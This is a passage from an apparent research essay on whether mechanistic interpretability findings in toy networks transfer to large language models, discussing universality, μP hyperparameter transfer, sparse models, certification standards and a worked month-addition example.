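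Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately, for example by checking whether the insecticide on the nets kills local mosquitoes. Researchers could similarly test early checkpoints of a new model, since induction heads form early in training, though some of those heads later take on other functions. Khosrowi also suggests asking people how they would use the nets. Asking a language model how it works is less promising, because Claude described carrying the 1 when it had added by another method.

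### Universality as a way around the circle

If networks trained on similar tasks reliably developed the same mechanisms, researchers could extrapolate without examining the target model. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed such universality as a hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had found curve-detecting neurons in four image-recognition networks with different architectures. Some simple features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual dataset. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and said more work was needed to show whether such features were the rule or the exception.

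They thought that circuits research could continue if the hypothesis were false, but that researchers would have to concentrate on "a handful of models of particular societal importance" and hope that these stopped changing every year. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) makes the stronger claim that without universality, efforts to understand large language models would be "practically doomed to failure", because every network could solve the same task in its own way. This goes too far, because researchers have traced parts of Haiku's computation without assuming that other models work the same way. Without universality, they would have to repeat such work for each model, which would be a lot of work but not impossible.

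Later studies treat universality as a matter of degree. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that the ranking of programming languages by how much they share internally was similar across models of computer code, but the amount of sharing was not. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared networks trained from different seeds, up to the size of Pythia-70M. It concluded that they learn the same features, but the features' directions match only after a rotation. Tools that use activations, such as SAEs, should then transfer better than tools that use weights. But researchers need activations from both networks to find the rotation, so they still have to examine the target network.

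Barez and colleagues point out that if networks share algorithms but not internal representations, even a complete account of one model may fail to generalise to others. Much of the evidence for shared representations comes from similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile. The present evidence for universality is a good reason to look for a known mechanism in a new network, but not to assume it is there.

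### Small laboratories or direct study

Defenders of toy models point out that other sciences began with simple cases. Gregor Mendel studied heredity in peas because he could isolate their traits, cross the plants and count the results. Similarly, researchers can study a small transformer trained on modular addition to learn what a correct explanation looks like, and then ask which of its principles hold in larger models.

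A toy model can also be more informative than a narrow study of a large model. An explanation based on one kind of prompt may fail on others, as the circuits for box questions in Qwen2.5-7B did. In a toy network, researchers can often test an explanation on every possible input, so they at least know it is true of the toy.

Even some researchers who value toy models complain about detailed proposals with no step for checking the result in a real language model. Elegant hypotheses are easier to form in a toy model, and real models are messier. It is reasonable to object to stopping at the toy model, but this gives no reason to avoid starting with one.

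Others would skip toy models and study frontier models directly. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that frontier models differ so much in training data and design that researchers should analyse each one individually "rather than seeking universality". The main obstacle is the amount of work. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), the number of experiments needed to test a model's components by replacing their activations grows with the square of the number of components. The survey suggests automated circuit discovery and faster approximations as possible solutions.

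Even with automation, researchers still have to check tools for reading activations, and toy networks remain useful for that. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which such tools gave AI agents no advantage over transcripts alone in predicting how a model would behave under changed conditions.

Direct study also usually relies on a simplified substitute, such as an SAE or a transcoder. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested such substitutes in five families of language models with up to about 2 billion parameters. It compared the 20 most active features before and after a sentence was rephrased. In GPT-2's SAEs, replacing one word with a synonym could reduce the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer, on a scale where 1 means identical features. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, because its predicted next token changed after 21% of these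 replacements.

An SAE is still a safer basis for inference than a toy network, because researchers can run the SAE and the model on the same input and measure the mismatch. They can't do this with a toy network trained on lists of numbers, because it can't take the frontier model's input.

### Uses that need no transfer

The circle applies only when researchers use a toy model as evidence about a particular larger network. LaFollette and Shanks distinguished this use of animal models from their use as a source of hypotheses. *Evaluating animal models* calls their classification influential but flawed, and proposes one based on how scientists use models in practice. *Exemplary and Surrogate Models* makes a related distinction between a model that serves as an example of a group, as zebrafish do for vertebrates, and one that stands in for a specific target, as rodents do for humans. Similarly,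 a two-layer transformer can serve as an example of transformers in general or as a substitute for Claude, and only the second role requires it to resemble Claude.

Toy models can show that something is possible. The network that stores two features in one dimension proves that superposition can occur. But a larger model may use a different mechanism from the one found in a toy model. For example, a one-layer transformer with two attention heads can perfectly solve a symbolic version of the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", while GPT-2, trained on ordinary text, uses several types of head across many layers for the task.

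A single toy example can also refute a general claim. Some readers took an early Anthropic paper to mean that any one-layer transformer without MLPs is equivalent to a list of rules of the form "if X appeared earlier and the current token is Y, make Z more likely". Anthropic's researchers had not intended a claim that strong, and a language with four strings (ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT) disproves it.

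The task is to predict the last letter from the first three. Let r(X) be the amount by which the rule for an earlier letter X favours T over F after Q. The effects of separate rules add up, so getting all four strings right requires

r(A) + r(C) > 0 and r(B) + r(D) > 0

r(A) + r(D) < 0 and r(B) + r(C) < 0

The two sums in the first line add up to r(A) + r(B) + r(C) + r(D), which must be positive. The two in the second line add up to the same total, which must be negative, so no such rules exist. A constant preference for T or F after Q would not remove the contradiction, because it would add the same amount to both totals.

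A one-layer transformer with two heads can nevertheless solve the task. The first head attends to B if it is present and otherwise to the second letter, where C pushes the answer towards T and D towards F. The second head attends to A if it is present and otherwise to the second letter, where C pushes the answer towards F and D towards T. Attending to A or B has no effect on the answer, so exactly one head determines the answer for each string. This works because a head's attention weights sum to one, so attending more to B means attending less to C or D.

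The earlier tests of SAEs on artificial data similarly show that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well but recover the underlying features poorly. Only evidence from Gemma can show whether an SAE for Gemma has this fault.

Toy models can also suggest hypotheses, including about problems first noticed in larger models. Olah and colleagues studied interference weights in a toy autoencoder because these accidental connections made it hard to explain a model's circuits in general, not just on one prompt. Researchers had developed attribution graphs mainly to avoid them. A wrong hypothesis does little harm if somebody tests it. The gradient-descent account of in-context learning was precise enough for Shen and colleagues to test its predictions in LLaMA, where they found several mismatches.

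Hypotheses matter because checking for a known mechanism is much easier than searching for an unknown one among billions of parameters. Kantamneni and Tegmark could test language models for the Clock because others had already worked it out in a one-layer network. The circle's third premise leaves out this benefit. Once researchers have confirmed a mechanism in the larger model, they no longer need the toy as evidence, but without it they might not have known what to look for.

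## What evidence would justify a transfer

Researchers who cannot examine a frontier model, or who want to predict how a future one will work, have to judge from other networks whether a finding is likely to hold in it. Steel's reply to the extrapolator's circle implies that partial knowledge of the target model can be enough, but it does not establish how much knowledge they need or what kind.

Engineering, causal inference and interpretability research each supply part of an answer, which the following procedure combines:

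1. State the claim, the models and inputs it covers, and the quantity of interest.
2. Check the claim within the toy, using other random seeds, an independent implementation and tests that separate it from rival explanations.
3. List the conditions that differ between the toy and the target.
4. Write down a prediction for the target, and a result that would refute it, before running any test.
5. Test the prediction at intermediate levels, changing one condition at a time.
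6. Intervene in the available model that is closest to the target.
7. Report the remaining uncertainty, including the conditions that nobody has tested.

The sequence is a synthesis, not a published standard, and nobody has tested whether findings that pass it transfer more reliably than others. Most of its parts have sources. Jakeman and colleagues recommend that modellers specify at the outset their quantities of interest and the conditions under which they will verify, calibrate, validate and use the model. The checks within the toy model correspond to verification, and the intermediate levels correspond to the validation hierarchy that engineers use. The rule of changing one condition at a time comes from Liu. The order of the steps and the requirement for a written refutation at that point in the sequence come from the synthesis itself.

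### Stating a claim that could turn out false

The claim "This head detects repeated names" is hard to transfer because it does not specify what would count as the same result in another network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers name the exact quantity that would answer their question and the interventions they need to measure it. Its example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusal from the activations, they contain information about refusal. If changing the activations makes the model refuse, they affect refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the same change would work against a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training.

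Several explanations may also fit the same evidence. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, accuracy could not distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm, but a test of the logits could. A toy finding is ready to transfer only once researchers have found a test that distinguishes it from each serious rival explanation.

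Showing that a part matters does not show what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the zebra finch. Temporarily silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden loss partly reflects disruption to other regions. Language models can also compensate when researchers remove an attention head, by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend predicting which intermediate quantities should change, where in the network and in which direction, as well as the effect on the output.

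They also advise looking for the level of description that stays the same when the seed, task or model size changes. In one study they cite, individual SAE features differed between training runs, but the groups of directions those features occupied were reproducible. A claim about a group might therefore have held even though a claim that a particular feature would reappear would have been wrong.

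Researchers can make some of these checks formal in a toy network. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes axioms for deciding whether a description approximately captures a network's computation part by part, and applies them to the modular-addition transformer and to a transformer trained on a logic problem. Passing such a test makes an explanation more precise and so easier to refute in a larger network, but it provides no evidence about that network.

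### Changing one condition at a time

Liu uses the term "interpolation" for moving gradually from a toy model to a real one. If the two models behave differently, their behavior must change somewhere along any path between them, and finding where helps to explain the difference.

One of Liu's students was studying an image-generating model that behaved unexpectedly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The student reproduced the behaviour with a small network trained on points in a plane, but a measure that worked on this toy model failed on the original. Both the network and the data had changed, so the failure could have come from either. Liu suggested keeping the large network and training it on only ten images, one from each class. If the measure worked there, the likely cause of the original failure would be the complexity of the photographs, while another failure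 would point to the network.

Researchers can also start from the real model and work towards the toy one. In another project, a simple dataset did not reproduce a behaviour seen on real data, and attempts to make the dataset more realistic failed. The group then noticed that the real data had an adjustable parameter, which they could use to simplify the data instead.

In their Wikipedia experiment on feature geometry, Prieto and colleagues changed only the data, so they could attribute the new clusters to the correlations in the text. By contrast, a one-layer network trained on modular addition differs from Llama in depth, data, task and size. When the two use different methods, the comparison alone does not show which difference is responsible.

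Interpolating between a toy model and its target can miss effects that depend on a combination of conditions. Suppose the two differ in six ways, and researchers can set each condition to its simple or realistic version. Changing one condition at a time from toy to target tests only seven of the 64 possible combinations. Those tests could miss, for example, that depth might make no difference with artificial data but a large difference with natural text. The last step, from the largest open model to a frontier model, is also the hardest to divide, because it usually changes size, training data and post-training together, and outsiders cannot change them separately.

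### A theory of what has to match

Extrapolating from a small system to a large one is safer with a theory of which quantities must match between them, as the Reynolds number must in aerodynamics. The nearest equivalent in deep learning concerns hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, of which the learning rate is the most important. Testing many learning rates on a very large model is too expensive, so developers would like to find the best one on a small model and copy it.

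A learning rate tuned on a small network often fails when copied directly to a larger one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted by roughly a factor of ten when its width grew from 256 to 8,192. The paper explains the problem using a sum of n random numbers with an average of zero, multiplied by a constant c to keep the result at a useful size. The sum typically grows as √n, so the best c for 100 numbers is ten times too large for 10,000. But if c is written as α/√n, the same α works for both.

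Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP, applies this idea to networks. It scales each type of layer's initial weights and learning rate with width, so that a training step changes every layer's output by a similar amount whatever the width. The best base learning rate then stays about the same across widths. *Tensor Programs V* used a model with 40 million parameters to choose settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the search used 7% as much compute as training the larger model. This shows that the settings were good, but nobody searched at full size to check whether they were the best.

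The paper gives a theoretical justification for transfer across width, but only experimental evidence for transfer across depth, batch size and training time. It lists weight decay among the settings that do not transfer. For years, the link between μP's theory and the stable learning rate was a conjecture. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) then proved it for linear networks, which are much simpler than transformers.

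Later tests found limits to transfer in areas the theory barely covered. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), a learning rate chosen on a network 128 wide and 12 layers deep worked well in wider networks of the same depth, but not in a much deeper one. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) confirmed transfer across width but found that longer training runs needed lower learning rates. It corrected for this with a cube-root rule, under which a run eight times as long would use half the learning rate.

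A more surprising problem affects width itself. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, studied why the method works in language models. For a layer with weights W and output Y, they write the effect of one training step as

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = r · ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

where ΔW and ΔY are the changes in the weights and the output, and r measures how well the weight changes line up with the layer's inputs, compared with the weights themselves. The aim is to keep the left side the same at every width. μP assumes that r grows as the square root of width, so a network 16 times wider should have relative weight changes a quarter as large. In the models that Kosson and colleagues trained, this held only briefly at the start. After that, r fell to about 1 at every width, so the relative weight changes should have been equal.

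Weight decay made the relative weight changes equal across network widths. Later in training, these changes settle at a level proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay strength. For a network 16 times wider, μP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, the relative changes fall to a quarter, as μP prescribes, and the learning rate transfers poorly. In the version that works, developers multiply λ by 16, which cancels the reduction. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly helps by keeping early steps small, and that a different schedule for the start of training can largely replace it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise summarises research in which μP helps mostly early in training.

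Hyperparameter transfer therefore supports extrapolation less broadly than its early success suggested. The prediction held as models grew much larger, even though part of its explanation was wrong and following that explanation throughout training would have given worse results. Developers can accept this because they need only a good learning rate and can measure the loss, but a similar error would make a claim about a mechanism false.

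Interpretability has only parts of such a theory. One is the critical width above which Guo and colleagues' toy autoencoder represents every feature. Networks with the same ratio of actual width to critical width might be comparable, but nobody can calculate that ratio for a language model without knowing how many features it has.

### Models built as a middle level

Researchers can also build networks that fall between toy models and ordinary language models. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, published in 2025, are trained to predict computer code with most of their weights forced to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed every part of the model that the task did not require and examined what was left.

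One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit detects a quotation mark and classifies it as single or double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. People can follow this circuit connection by connection, which is rarely possible in an ordinary model.

Making the weights sparser made the circuits easier to understand but the model worse at prediction. Larger models improved this trade-off, but it was difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's parameters.

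Sparse models are a useful intermediate between toy models and frontier models because they learn from realistic data but have few connections between neurons. Having few connections may still affect the mechanism a model learns. It could discourage the model from spreading a computation across many neurons, which an ordinary "dense" model might do. A circuit found in a sparse model is therefore a hypothesis about dense models.

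OpenAI's researchers took a first step towards testing such hypotheses with "bridges", learned maps that translate activations between a sparse model and a dense one. They changed an interpretable activation in the sparse model, translated the change and observed its effect on the dense model, though they describe the results as preliminary. A bridge also requires access to the dense model's activations, so outsiders cannot use one to study a closed model. Because the sparse model learns to match a particular dense one, it resembles the transcoders used on Claude more than an independent toy model whose findings happen to transfer.

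### How much evidence a decision needs

The same evidence can justify one decision and not another. V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' 2018 standard for computational models of medical devices, applies this principle. Users first define the question they want to answer and the model's role in answering it. They then assess how much the model influences the decision compared with other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Together, these two factors determine the model's risk, which sets how rigorous the verification, validation and treatment of uncertainty must be.

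A model that helps doctors diagnose patients carries less risk if they also have scans and a clinical examination than if they rely on the model alone. A wrong diagnosis does the same harm either way, but the model has less influence on the diagnosis when doctors have other evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration relies heavily on the standard in its 2023 guidance on simulations submitted by device makers.

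The evidence needed to justify a transfer depends on the consequences of being wrong. In interpretability, choosing the next experiment requires relatively little evidence. If a toy network suggests looking for a circuit in the early layers of a large model, a wrong suggestion wastes some time and computing, so a plausible mechanism and a test that takes little of either are enough. Certifying a deployed model requires much more, especially if a developer relies on a mechanism found in a smaller network to argue that the deployed one is safe. Behavioural tests and monitoring would make the decision depend less on that argument, but toy-model evidence should carry almost no weight without an intervention on the deployed model. This requirement still applies when nobody can obtain the necessary evidence, and the developer should then not rely on the claim.

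The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's "general logic". *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether current interpretability methods could meet this standard, by asking whether two competent analysts would describe the same model in the same way. The test used GPT-2 Small and the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published implementations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement for the regulator.

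Two analyses led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour came from many parts, mostly in early layers. The next, from 28%, was that it came from a few parts, mostly in late layers. Some of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, from 10 connections to 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and asked only whether they were mainly in early, middle or late layers, the disagreement fell to 27%. More than half of the usable analyses also relied on a single measure of success, because analyses using the other measures often failed to produce a circuit that met the threshold. The 73% figure depends on the study's design, but even 27% is a serious problem for a filing about one small, heavily studied model.

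Mahale proposes accepting such evidence only if at least a fraction 1 − α of the analyses agree on the same statement, where α is the disagreement that a regulator will tolerate. With α at 0.2, the requirement is 80%, far above the 41% observed. This is a sensible minimum, but analysts who all use the same flawed method could easily meet it. Agreement of 41% is still useful for choosing an experiment, since a researcher loses little by checking the early layers first.

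Certification also needs statistics that account for how researchers run tests. They often watch results as they arrive, change the test inputs and search for counterexamples, which makes ordinary error bars unreliable. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats each test as a draw of an input and an intervention, and gives error bars that remain valid when researchers choose the next test based on earlier results. These error bars apply only to the population of inputs and interventions that the researchers defined.

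### Proposals for grading claims

Three proposals from 2026 would make it easier to judge how well a mechanism claim is supported. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) calls for researchers to develop shared guidelines through continuous public review. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods differed. The paper proposes a platform to collect replications, failed experiments and criticisms that now get lost in forums and private messages. Early guidelines include running a method on a random network, where it should find nothing, and reporting unfavourable examples. Lan and colleagues warn against treating the guidelines as a definitive checklist.

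*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes a narrower requirement, that a paper making a causal claim should list the assumptions behind it, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed. For example, researchers who replace a head's activations usually assume that the replacement does not activate some other, normally inactive circuit. Lin and Liu found no section listing such assumptions in any of ten papers they examined. They report the same for another 30, but the coders for those papers worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. The coders also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed their assumptions. The audit is therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is, but the proposed rule would take little work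 to follow, and the case for it doesn't depend on the audit.

Only Mechanistic Validity, an online project updated in May 2026, grades claims. Its five grades are proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated, and validated within a stated scope. A claim's weakest type of evidence limits its grade, and each verdict must name the claim's scope and the main missing evidence. The project's pages name no author or institution, so the only basis for trusting a grade is the reasons given for it.

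Mechanistic Validity applies the scheme to 13 published claims. Modular addition and superposition receive the top grade, but only within toy models. Induction heads come next, graded "triangulated". Seven claims are graded "causally suggestive" and three "proposed". However, the project applies its scheme inconsistently, listing two circuits as "causally suggestive" on one page and as typical of "mechanistically supported" on another.

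Its *Case Study* of modular addition also overstates the evidence. It attributes 100% of the network's computation to the rotation algorithm, but Nanda and colleagues' formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits. It treats the periodic structure in the weights as ruling out other algorithms, but networks that use the Pizza algorithm also have circular embeddings. It also states that whether real models use such representations for arithmetic is unknown, but Kantamneni and Tegmark had already found three language models that do.

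The three proposals could work together, because public review could expose mistakes like these and disclosed assumptions would give reviewers something specific to check. None of them is designed to judge a claim about a model that nobody has examined. A claim needs external evidence to count as "triangulated", but holding in two neighbouring sizes of one model family is enough to meet that requirement. The importance of induction heads for few-shot learning faded over a much wider range of sizes. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) instead has an AI system rerun the code behind interpretability research, and tries this on 30 outputs from people and AI agents. Rerunning the code can expose a result that does not follow from the experiment, but it cannot show that a result holds in another model.

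### One claim taken through the procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a frontier model adds months by one-step rotation, as the toy network does. The claim needs a defined scope, which might be questions such as "what month is six months after August?", with steps of up to 12 months, that the model answers immediately without writing out its reasoning. The researcher could then measure the share of trials in which turning the model's circle of months by one position, while leaving its other number representations unchanged, moves its answer by one month.

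In the toy model, the researcher would train several networks from different seeds and check whether their logits depend on the difference between the inputs, which would suggest that they use the Pizza algorithm. A network that adds modulo 12 has only 144 possible inputs, so the researcher could test all of them. But 30% of 144 is 43 training examples, compared with about 3,800 in the original experiment, and the network might memorise them without learning a general method. A larger modulus would avoid this problem but would make the toy model differ from the target in another way.

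The language model differs from the toy in its depth, its training on natural text, its post-training and the way it splits numbers into tokens. The toy also adds two numbers of the same kind, whereas the question combines a month with a number of steps. Probably the most important difference is that a language model has to learn ordinary addition anyway. It could use ordinary addition for months too and then convert the sum to a month. Nothing in the toy's task favors this method.

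The researcher could check for that rival with the copying test that Feucht and colleagues used on Llama. A model that rotates in one step should represent sums of 9 and 21 the same way, because both lead to September. The rotation claim fails if the model reliably outputs the full sum when the researcher copies each result into an ordinary addition problem. Failing to find the full sum would be weaker evidence for rotation, since the researcher might have looked in the wrong place. The test of turning the circle would still have to succeed.

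For the intermediate levels, the researcher could start with a small transformer trained only on month questions, then add ordinary sums to its training data, changing nothing else. Further steps would add layers and then natural text. If rotation disappeared when the sums were added, the likely reason would be that the model was reusing ordinary addition. The researcher could test this explanation further by training a small language model on text without sums, which should make it more likely to use rotation.

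The prediction failed in Llama-3.1-8B, the closest model that has been tested directly, because the full sum was present in the model. The researcher could repeat the test on a much larger open model, preferably one that reads numbers digit by digit, before making claims about a closed model.

The only direct test so far counts against the claim, but a frontier model might have a modular method that Llama lacked. One tested model gives no basis for a numerical probability. Researchers choosing an experiment on a frontier model have good reason to look for the ordinary sum first, but certifying how that model handles dates would require testing the model itself.
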